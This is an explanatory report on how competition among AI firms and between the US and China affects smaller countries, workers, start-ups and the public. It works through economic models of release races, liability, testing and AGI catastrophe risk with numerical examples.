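# How competition over AI between firms and states affects smaller and less powerful parties

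## Who makes the decisions, who is affected and what gives a party influence

Companies compete to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and win customers for them, while the governments of the United States and China compete for the economic and military strength they expect AI to bring. Together, a few companies and these two governments decide most questions about advanced AI, including who builds it, who may use it and on what terms. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, the Cornell computing researcher Vashistha (2026) argues that this leaves the rest of the world with little say. As summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the argument is that schools, hospitals and government offices everywhere are adopting AI, but people in a few places choose the safety standards, the languages that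 models support and the values that models reflect.

A *weaker party* is a person, firm, group or state that is affected by a decision about AI but has little power to change it. Smaller countries, small firms, workers who prepare training data, people who live near data centres, employees who raise safety concerns and ordinary users can all be in this position. They can still benefit a good deal from AI, even with almost no influence over it. In Singapore, for example, 61% of people use generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th in the world, according to the yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

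### The deciding parties

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In the United States, the developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. These companies decide when a model is ready for *deployment*, which means making it available to everyone or to selected users. They also decide how much testing to do first, what to charge and where to put the data centres.

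How a developer releases a model matters especially to outsiders. If it keeps the model on servers it controls and lets customers send requests through a programming interface, or API, it can later raise the price or withdraw the service. If it publishes the model's trained parameters, creating an *open-weight model*, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and the developer cannot take it back. Of 95 notable models from 2025, Stanford HAI found 45 available through an API. Open weights without restrictions on use were the second most common form of release.

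Universities have almost dropped out of this work. In the same set, companies produced 87 models and academic groups working alone produced one. American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, according to the updated count in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the count gives a rough idea of who leads but doesn't cover everyone who builds AI.

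Developers are driven partly by the hope of a *first-mover advantage*, the extra market share or power gained by releasing or developing a technology first. Raconteur's *Value of European VC deals masks volume decline* (2026) points to internet firms that moved early, attracted more users because they already had users, and came to dominate their markets. AI models may not work the same way, since a customer can often replace one model with another. OpenAI started the commercial boom with ChatGPT in 2022, yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies may still act on the hope of a lasting lead, even if they don't achieve one.

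Investors decide which companies can afford to keep competing. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, of which $285.9 billion went to American firms and $12.4 billion to Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. These figures understate China's spending because they leave out state money. Chinese government investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of venture investment worldwide, according to data from the research firm CB Insights in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

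Much of that money goes on *compute*, the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google therefore rents chips to a company whose models compete with its own. So does xAI, which agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year.

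Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI made this estimate by converting every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors based on peak speed, which only approximates how useful a chip is in practice. Ownership also differs from use, and the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at that time, because much of it went to other work, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see.

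The choice of supplier narrows again further back in the supply chain. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. A step like this, which few can perform and everyone else depends on, is called a *chokepoint*.

The US and Chinese governments influence the companies through export restrictions and funding. The US government's best-known instrument is the *export control*, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Nvidia and its rival AMD have designed chips that comply with these rules so they could keep selling to Chinese customers. Even so, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That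 leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. China's government relies more on directing money, and in March 2025 it announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

Each government also decides how far to restrain its own companies, and the rivalry discourages restraint. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to pace development so that safety measures can keep up, but also wants democratic countries to stay ahead of China. Kumari suggests that countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race.

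### Why the label depends on the decision

A government with no chip industry is in a weak position when it wants to buy processors from foreign companies and a foreign state may restrict the sales. At home, the same government can decide to use software to assess benefit claims or monitor the streets, and its citizens are then the weaker party.

Frontier developers can also be powerful in one relationship and weak in another. Anthropic sets terms for its customers, but when it clashed with the US administration in 2026 over how the Department of War could use its models, the administration designated it a supply-chain risk to national security. Newman (2026), a fellow at the think tank Chatham House, notes in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that no American firm had received that designation before. Newman uses the episode to argue that private companies have become geopolitical powers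 and have reached the negotiating table ahead of most states. The argument rests partly on size, as Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual output. That comparison overstates Nvidia's size, because market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while national output covers only one. The clash with Anthropic could also support the opposite conclusion, that a determined government can still penalise one of the most valuable AI companies in the world. Newman has better evidence for the narrower claim that companies have reached the table ahead of most states, since governments now depend on private firms for satellite communications, cyber defence and AI, and few countries are home to such firms.

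Some weaker parties have no dealings with the deciding company. They can still suffer an *external harm*, which is harm to others that the party causing it does not pay for. Newman mentions an example from the misuses of Claude that Anthropic, the model's developer, described in September 2026. It was an operation against a Southeast Asian government agency that aimed to extract civilian records. The people in those records may never have used or heard of Claude. They could not have avoided the risk by choosing another product, and no AI company would have to pay for any loss they suffered unless a court or a law required it.

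### Four sources of influence

Whether an affected party can push back depends mostly on whether it can buy elsewhere, controls something others need, has legal rights, or is represented where the decision is made.

The power to buy elsewhere lets a customer ask for a lower price or better terms, and the threat to leave may work even if the customer never carries it out. This power depends on how many sellers there are, how much switching costs and how far the alternatives lag in capability, a gap known as the *frontier premium*. An open-weight model gives a small customer a real alternative if it is nearly as good as the best closed model, but only for undemanding work if it is much worse.

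A weaker party gains influence when it controls something a stronger party needs, because the stronger party then has to ask for it. TSMC is the extreme case. Land, electricity, rare skills and a large domestic market can give a party the same kind of influence on a smaller scale, but only if they are hard to find elsewhere. A region that offers cheap power to a data-centre builder has little leverage if ten other regions offer the same.

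Legal rights let a party insist on something even when it has nothing to offer in return. They may come from a contract, an employment statute, a privacy law or a rule on *liability*, the share of the harm that the law makes the responsible party pay for. Their value depends on enforcement. A right that takes years and a large legal budget to use is worth more to a company than to a person, and a right under one country's law may be of little help against a company in another.

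A party can gain influence through a place on a board, an invitation to a summit or a chance to testify before legislators. Industry's share of witnesses at legislative hearings on AI nearly tripled, from 13% to 37%, while the academic share fell to 15%, according to Stanford HAI. Companies can also buy advertising to make their case. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the head of Scale AI, a firm that supplies training data, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, urging him to win "the AI War". Testimony and advertisements show who had a chance to persuade lawmakers, but they do not prove that lawmakers were persuaded.

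These sources of influence can partly substitute for one another. A company that controls a chokepoint will usually get a seat if it asks for one. A party with a seat but no other source of influence can speak, but the others may ignore it.

### A government, a data worker and a start-up

Most governments of small countries that want AI for their hospitals and tax offices cannot rely on facilities at home. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a University of Oxford finding that only 32 countries host data centres with the compute that advanced AI development needs. These governments can buy from American or Chinese companies or run an open-weight model on rented machines. But changing supplier is slow once several ministries have built their services around one, and choosing between American and Chinese suppliers is also a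 diplomatic decision.

Depending on the United States or China carries its own risk. According to *Capability club*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, the United States used its technological dominance to press even Britain, a close ally, for concessions on trade and regulation. The commentary proposes that *middle powers*, countries with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China, pool money and computing facilities. A small country might join such a group, but it would bring little that the others lack unless it has some speciality. Singapore and Switzerland, for instance, have more AI researchers and developers per head than any other country. Without a speciality, a small country's main asset is its government's legal authority over companies that operate on its territory. But a company can respond to a strict law by staying out of a small market,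 and the country has no ordinary legal right to make a foreign state let it buy that state's chips.

Contract data workers have far fewer sources of influence. Developers need people to label images, write model answers and judge which of two replies is better, and they often hire them through intermediaries. One of these, Mercor, connects AI developers with experts in particular subjects, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. The valuation shows the demand for the work but not what the workers earn. Workers' ability to switch to another intermediary depends on whether others are hiring and how long they can go without pay. A specialist in a rare branch of medicine has leverage because developers need that expertise. A person who labels street scenes usually lacks such leverage, although thousands of them might have it if they stopped work together. Legal protection depends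 on the country and on whether the law treats the worker as an employee or an independent contractor. Workers have no formal role in decisions at the intermediary or at the developer whose model they improve, and they may not even know which developer that is.

A start-up that builds its product on another company's model seems better placed, at least as a customer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer models from several developers through their cloud services, including open-weight models, so a start-up can switch quickly if it has designed its software to work with more than one. But if its own customers insist on the best model available, it depends on one or two suppliers. Those suppliers set the price and contract terms, and any of them may decide to sell a competing product.

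The start-up mostly controls its customers and its staff, both of which can be valuable. In 2025 Google hired key people from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI tools for writing code, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. Such a deal rewards the people the larger company wants, but it does not necessarily strengthen the start-up's position with its suppliers.

Not every start-up can raise enough money to train its own model. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% in 2025, which suggests that entry was still possible. But in the first nine months of 2026 the number of AI investment deals fell by 21% from a year earlier, even as the total sum nearly tripled. CB Insights put the average deal across all kinds of start-up at $49.8 million and the median at $3.4 million, so the typical founder gained very little from the boom. In the third quarter about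 a third of the world's venture capital went to 27 companies, according to Crunchbase data in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). A founder outside that group will probably keep renting another company's model, and their power to bargain over the terms depends on how good the next-best model is.

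## Why competing firms release AI early and who pays for it

A developer that keeps testing a finished model gives its rivals time to release theirs first. If early customers tend to stay, each developer has a reason to hurry, even when they would all earn more if they all waited. This can cause a *race to the bottom*, in which each developer takes less care than it would if they all decided together.

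*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when competing firms release AI early. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI product immediately or test it first and release it later. Anyone who uses the model has to make up the numbers, because nobody can measure the chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster. But the model still distinguishes what the firm, its users and everyone else can expect, and it shows when a firm gains from releasing early.

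### One firm with no rival

The product is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which before release. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 per period, and all other amounts are measured in units of that profit. An unsafe product always causes harm in the period when the firm releases it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Chance that the product is unsafe |
| C | Benefit to users of a safe product, beyond the price they pay |
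| D | Total harm from an unsafe product |
| L | Liability, the part of D that the firm pays |
| β | Test quality, the chance that testing reveals an unsafe product |
| ρ | Correlation of the two firms' risks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) |
| k | Market share that a firm keeps if it releases first and its rival follows |
| δ | Weight of the second period compared with the first |

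The table below covers a single firm in a single period, with λ = 0.15, C = 1, D = 20 and L = 4. Its last column weights each outcome by its probability.

| Party | If safe (85%) | If unsafe (15%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | +1 | −4 | +0.25 |
| Users | +1 | 0 | +0.85 |
| People harmed | 0 | −16 | −2.4 |
| Total | +2 | −20 | −1.3 |

The firm releases the product because it expects to gain 0.25. Users gain too. The people harmed lose almost ten times as much as the firm gains, even after counting the firm's payment of 4 to them. If the state kept that payment as a fine, their expected loss would be 3.

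With these numbers, the firm releases whenever the risk is below 1/(1 + L), which is 20%. Society as a whole benefits only when the risk is below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D), about 9%. Between 9% and 20%, releasing is profitable for the firm but makes society as a whole worse off.

Higher liability can close that gap. The firm's expected result is (1 − λ) − λL, while the expected total for everyone is (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD. Dividing the total by 1 + C gives (1 − λ) − λD/(1 + C), which equals the firm's expected result if L = D/(1 + C). In the example, L would need to be 20/2 = 10. The firm would then expect 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 and hold back.

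The right liability is only half the harm because the firm receives only half the benefit of release, and the rest goes to users. If the firm paid for all the harm, it would be too cautious. At a risk of 7%, for instance, release would produce a total gain of 0.46, but a firm liable for the full harm of 20 would expect to lose 0.47 and would keep the product off the market.

### Testing, or letting the public find out

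With a second period, the firm can release now, learn from experience whether the product is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. It can instead spend the first period testing. In the model, a test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β. If β is 0.7, a clean result lowers the risk in the example from 15% to about 5%.

Releasing now is worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL to the firm. Waiting, which means testing first and releasing the product if the test is clean, is worth δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]. If both periods count equally (δ = 1) and liability L is 4, releasing now is worth 1.1 and waiting is worth 0.67. If liability is 10, waiting is worth more, at 0.4 compared with 0.2 for releasing now.

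This works only if the test is good enough. With β = 0.4 and liability of 10, releasing after a clean test has a negative expected value for the firm, while releasing immediately is still worth 0.2 because the firm learns the truth and can withdraw. The total for society is also positive, at 0.4, but the people harmed have an expected loss of 1.5. They bear much of the loss from an experiment that informs the firm and benefits its future customers.

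### Why two firms go first when both would rather wait

Now add a second firm. Suppose that λ = 0.25, L = 4, k = 0.9 and δ = 1, with a perfect test (β = 1) and perfectly correlated risks (ρ = 1). Two developers might come close to perfect correlation if they trained similar systems on similar data and so shared the same hidden flaw. Each firm's expected profit depends on what both firms do:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
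|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| **Firm releases now** | 0.425 | 0.25 |

If both firms wait, there is a 75% chance that the test finds no problem and they split the second-period profit, so each expects 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If only one firm releases early, it earns 1 in the first period and 0.9 in the second if the product is safe, and pays 4 if it isn't, so it expects 0.75 × 1.9 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.425. The firm that waited gets the remaining tenth of the market if the product is safe, so it expects 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. If both release immediately, they split the profits and the liability, so each expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25.

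Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release now and earn 0.25 each. They would earn 0.375 each if both waited.

The firms' loss is small beside the effect on others. Assume again that C = 1 and D = 20:

| Party | Both wait | Both release now |
|---|---|---|
| The two firms together | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Users | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| People harmed | 0 | −4 |
| Total | +1.5 | −2 |

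Users do better when firms race because they get a safe product one period sooner. The people harmed lose the protection of a test that would have caught every unsafe product.

One cautious firm can't protect the public in this example. If it waits alone, its expected profit falls to 0.075, while its rival serves the whole market in the first period and exposes the public to the same expected harm.

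Whether the firms race depends on k, the share of the market that the first firm to release can keep. With the other numbers unchanged, k must exceed about 83% for releasing early to be the better choice whatever the rival does. Below about 67%, both firms wait. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect the first firm to have a large advantage. Data from users can improve a model, a developer's own models can speed up work on the next one, and customers may not want to replace an AI agent that has learned their habits.

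Such an advantage may not last. The research institute RAND describes one view in which rivals erase an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) through investment and imitation, and another in which the leader stays ahead permanently. Even a mistaken belief in a lasting lead is enough to start a race. A firm that expects to keep 90% of the market will hurry even if it ends up with only 60%.

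Correlation between the firms' risks matters because being first is worth most when the rival's product will also prove safe and compete for the same customers. In the example, the expected gain from releasing before the rival is 0.3 if the risks are perfectly correlated and 0.225 if they are unrelated. A firm that releases early alone also loses 0.25, so when the rival waits, early release is the better choice in the first case but not the second.

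Liability of 10, the amount the formula gives for this harm, would end the race. But the formula does not always stop competing firms from racing. If total harm were 8 instead of 20, it would give 8/2 = 4, which these firms already face, and they would still race. Society would get a total of 1 instead of the 1.5 it would get if both waited. Liability can make the two firms weigh harm correctly as a pair, but each still wants to take customers from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest weakening first-mover advantages and encouraging more varied technology. Where that isn't enough, they see a case for direct, risk-based regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

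### Fear of missing out

When k is between 67% and 83%, each firm wants to do whatever its rival does. At k = 80%, for example, if the rival waits, a firm gets 0.375 by waiting and 0.35 by releasing. If the rival releases, it gets 0.15 by waiting and 0.25 by releasing. So whether both firms wait or both release, neither can do better by switching alone.

Choi and colleagues call the rush to release AI early a race driven by fear of missing out. Such a race is easier to stop than one in which hurrying is always the better choice, because if one firm believably promises to wait, the other no longer has a reason to hurry. A rumour that a rival is about to release could give a firm a reason to hurry.

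They also find that this fear greatly widens the range of conditions in which a race can occur. Even without it, weak liability can sustain a race. If liability equals only one period's profit, the two firms may race even when the product is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

### When each firm wants the other to go first

Competition can also make firms wait too long. If two firms' risks are closely correlated, one firm's release shows whether the other's product is safe. The second firm learns this without taking the risk itself, and can enter safely if the first release goes well.

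Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, with λ = 0.3, β = 0.7, L = 4, k = 0.6 and δ = 1. If both firms release now, each expects 0.1. But if only one releases now, the firm that waits expects 0.28, so each firm prefers to wait if its rival releases. If its rival waits, a firm expects to lose 0.08 by releasing first and to gain 0.044 by waiting too. Both firms therefore wait, and each expects less than half of the 0.1 it would expect if both released now.

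Economists would call this too little entry, judging it from the firms' point of view. If C = 1 and total harm is 20, society loses 3.2 from immediate release and about 1.7 from waiting, so it is better off with the delay, though no release would be better still. If total harm is 8, society gains 0.4 from immediate release but only about 0.18 from waiting, so the delay leaves it worse off. Even then, waiting halves the expected loss of the people harmed, from 1.2 to about 0.6. Most of the loss from the delay falls on users.

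The firms' tests protect the public less well than they could because each firm keeps its result private. An unsafe product therefore reaches the market if either firm's test misses the flaw. If each test catches 70% of unsafe products and the tests fail independently, the chance of that is 51%, compared with 30% for one firm running one test. If the firms shared their results and both stopped whenever either test found a problem, the chance would fall to 9%.

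American developers may hesitate to share this much. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. The concern behind antitrust law is also reasonable, because rivals who agree to delay a product can protect their profits as well as the public.

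### More firms, more speed

Firms in the model choose when to release a product, but they can't pay to make it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a second model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to reach AGI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

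When more firms divide the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, because a firm that spends more on safety slows only itself down while the added safety protects every firm. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe.

The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm. Firms keep racing even above that number. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

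Consider a simplified case in which two equal firms are racing for a prize worth 10, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. A firm that stays in the race expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −16. If it leaves and its rival carries on with the same risk, it expects −20, so it does better by staying even though it expects to lose either way.

If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the figures would be −196 and −200, so staying would still be better by 4. A loss that falls equally on every firm does not change the comparison, so even a very large one deters no one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point about the timing of release. Liability works differently because only the responsible firm pays it.

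The argument depends on the firm believing that leaving would not reduce the danger. If leaving lowered the risk from 20% to 15%, the firm would expect to lose 15 by leaving and 16 by staying, so it would leave. A firm that sees itself as one small competitor among many can more easily believe that its restraint makes no difference.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on catastrophe risk reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because developers spend part of them on safety, so a limit on computing power meant to reduce the risk could raise it. The economists see possible benefits in fewer competitors, binding commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public project that competes with private firms.

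Fewer competitors would also leave customers less able to buy elsewhere, a loss the model does not include. Part of Choi and colleagues' approach to safety is the opposite, to widen access through public support for open models and more computing power for academic researchers. The two approaches can coexist if the researchers who gain access study AI without joining the race.

Developers could also improve safety by giving customers less computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats serving customers as a third use of a developer's computing power, alongside capability research and safety research. In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Among the rules tested, cutting capability research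 as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. If the assumption is roughly right, developers could become much safer without losing ground in the race, but their customers would get reduced service.

### What firms can see of one another

In both race models, firms decide once how fast to go, but real developers can watch their rivals and respond. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

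*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop at any time but can't restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology, because a firm thinking of stopping knows that its rival will notice and then have reason to stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, making disaster certain, even though each would like the race to end, because neither wants to stop first.

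Much of the work that a developer's rivals need to monitor happens inside the company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) therefore models a lag between a developer's internal capabilities and those outsiders can observe. A public promise to slow down is more credible if someone can check what the developer is training as well as what it is selling.

Executives who call for common rules may have commercial reasons as well as public-spirited ones. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a rule binding every firm relieves each one of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. The executives' statements are consistent with the models, but they are weak evidence that the executives would accept a rule that took away their lead.

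### When a firm cannot take its product back

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and that the harm then stops. That may be true of a model that runs on the firm's own servers, but not of an open-weight model.

In the two-firm race, suppose an unsafe product causes harm of 20 in both periods. If the firms have to pay 4 each time, each expects to lose 0.25 by releasing together, so both prefer to wait. If they pay only once, their calculation doesn't change and they still race, while the expected loss to the people harmed rises from 4 to 9. Permanent harm makes firms more careful only if the amount they must pay grows with it, and a firm can't pay more than it owns.

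This complicates the proposal to support open-weight models. These models give customers an alternative to the first mover's product, which lowers k and weakens the reason to race. But they can't be withdrawn once released, and the rest of the calculation depends on being able to withdraw a model.

Some harm may also occur before release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger arises from developing the technology, and a disaster permanently ends all profits. Delaying a product launch would do little to reduce this risk if the developer kept training more powerful systems.

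### Rivals that are not alike

Choi and colleagues also assume that both firms have the same products, costs and liability, though they acknowledge that real companies differ in their attitude to safety. If one firm has little money to lose, a large liability may deter only its richer rival. A firm's position in the race may also matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind were more inclined towards unsafe choices. A model of two identical firms that start level cannot capture this.

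The main version of the model also leaves out price competition. When Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits and benefit consumers, a race arose under a wider range of conditions in one of the main cases they examined. Users can gain from lower prices while outsiders face a greater risk of early release.

### Whose harm is in the total

The single figure D does not distinguish between kinds of harm. When customers see a product fail, they can leave, so the firm has a commercial reason to fix it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore encourage firms to spend considerable amounts on preventing many ordinary accidents. For rare catastrophes, it argues that competition has the opposite effect, because developers who need to win the market now neglect long-term research. Competition for customers also does not protect outsiders,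 such as people whose government records an attacker steals using AI.

Adding everyone's gains and losses together also lets users' benefits cancel out strangers' losses. In the first example, the people harmed expected to lose 2.4 and the release was bad for society. If the benefit to users rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes, the total becomes +1.25, and the formula for the right liability gives 20/5 = 4, which is what the firm was already paying. The release is now good for society, but the people harmed still expect to lose 2.4.

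Under this formula, the more users benefit from a product, the less its maker owes to the people it harms. That may give the firm the right incentive, but it is a poor way to set compensation. A government could separate incentives from compensation by charging the firm for the whole harm, passing the money to victims, and paying the firm for the benefits it creates for users. With a 7% risk and the original benefit of 1, the firm would still release the product, the people harmed would expect no net loss, and taxpayers would expect to pay 0.93.

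## How being ahead or behind changes the risks a competitor takes

The two firms in Choi and colleagues' release race start even. Most real competitors are ahead of or behind someone, and their position affects how much danger they will accept to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, and its competitors have unequal abilities.

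In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working system is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working system, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward rivals. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

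Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it also takes on an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and maximum hostility, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it worries less about the risks of winning with low safety.

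The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1. At that value, dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

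More hostility and more teams raise the risk in every column, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. At maximum hostility, its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up. That lead averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the risks are 67% and 83%. When each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. In a two-team race at maximum hostility, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1.

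If skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the risk falls, and adding teams can lower it further. When µ = 5, hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the winner of a larger field is unlikely to be weak.

Later work is more favourable to rivals knowing each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that a state may neglect safety because it overestimates its rival, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead makes victory very likely. Seeing that a rival has stopped can end a race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but seeing that a rival is equally strong may make both sides hurry.

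### When a trailing state gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state would deploy a dangerous technology before knowing how to control it. The Centre for the Governance of AI released the paper as a draft, and it does not appear to have been published in a journal since.

In the draft's model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and either can overtake the other. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win a decisive advantage but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is the level of hostility, and a disaster is worth −1. Because e is always below 1, both states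 would rather lose than have a disaster.

In a simplified case, the trailing state is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing. A win is worth 0, a disaster −1, and a loss minus the level of hostility. With hostility of 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.45, so the state deploys. With hostility of 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and deploying −0.24, so it waits. It also waits at hostility of 0.5 if its technology is so poor that it has only a 5% chance of winning.

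A competitor that is behind is therefore dangerous when it dreads losing and is capable enough to have a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. Their result also fits the experiment in which players who fell behind leaned towards unsafe choices.

If such a laggard catches up, the closer race can be safer, because the laggard can now get the same performance from a technology it understands better. With moderate hostility or a weak laggard, a closer race is more dangerous, because the trailing state stays out of the race until it draws level and only then starts taking risks.

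The leading state can be careful while the trailing state holds back. It can deploy a weaker version or wait until it has mastered the technology. When hostility is very low, both states wait and neither causes a disaster. But if the trailing state is already deploying a risky version, each period of delay gives it another chance to cause a disaster. The leader then has a reason to deploy its own risky version and end the race.

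Making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one set of calculations, with hostility of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version. Neither state deploys that version before mastering the technology if the chance is above about 20%, but both deploy it at every stage if the chance is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though further improvement would bring it down again. A safety improvement is more likely to help between very hostile states, which are readier to deploy anyway.

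Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share small safety advances, or work on making a weaker version safe enough for states to prefer it. This advice is hard to follow because a researcher would have to know how close a foreign government was to deploying a weapon. Withholding a useful safeguard from a government that was going to deploy anyway would add to the danger.

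The main results hold when Stafford and colleagues add more racers or assume the harm falls only on the state that deploys. But where the model allows several stable outcomes, they study the least dangerous one, and real states may fail to coordinate on it.

### Rules for a few influential players

Some inequality may make a race easier to regulate. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated races among about 1,000 developers, each of which competed only with those it was linked to, its neighbours. Each developer either always took precautions, which took money and time, or never did. Developers occasionally compared their earnings with a neighbour's and were more likely to copy a neighbour that earned more.

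When the prize is close and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, competition favours developers who skip them at disaster risks between 33% and 78%, even though all developers would do better if everyone took precautions. Giving every developer the same number of links to others barely changes this. When a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common, although some regulation is still needed.

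The best-connected developers, or hubs, lean towards safety when the prize is close. When Cimpeanu and colleagues forced the hubs always to take precautions, many other developers followed. In races with a distant prize, one permanently cautious developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population cautious. This also happened where the risk was low and faster development would have been better for everyone, so requiring caution from the most influential developer can do harm.

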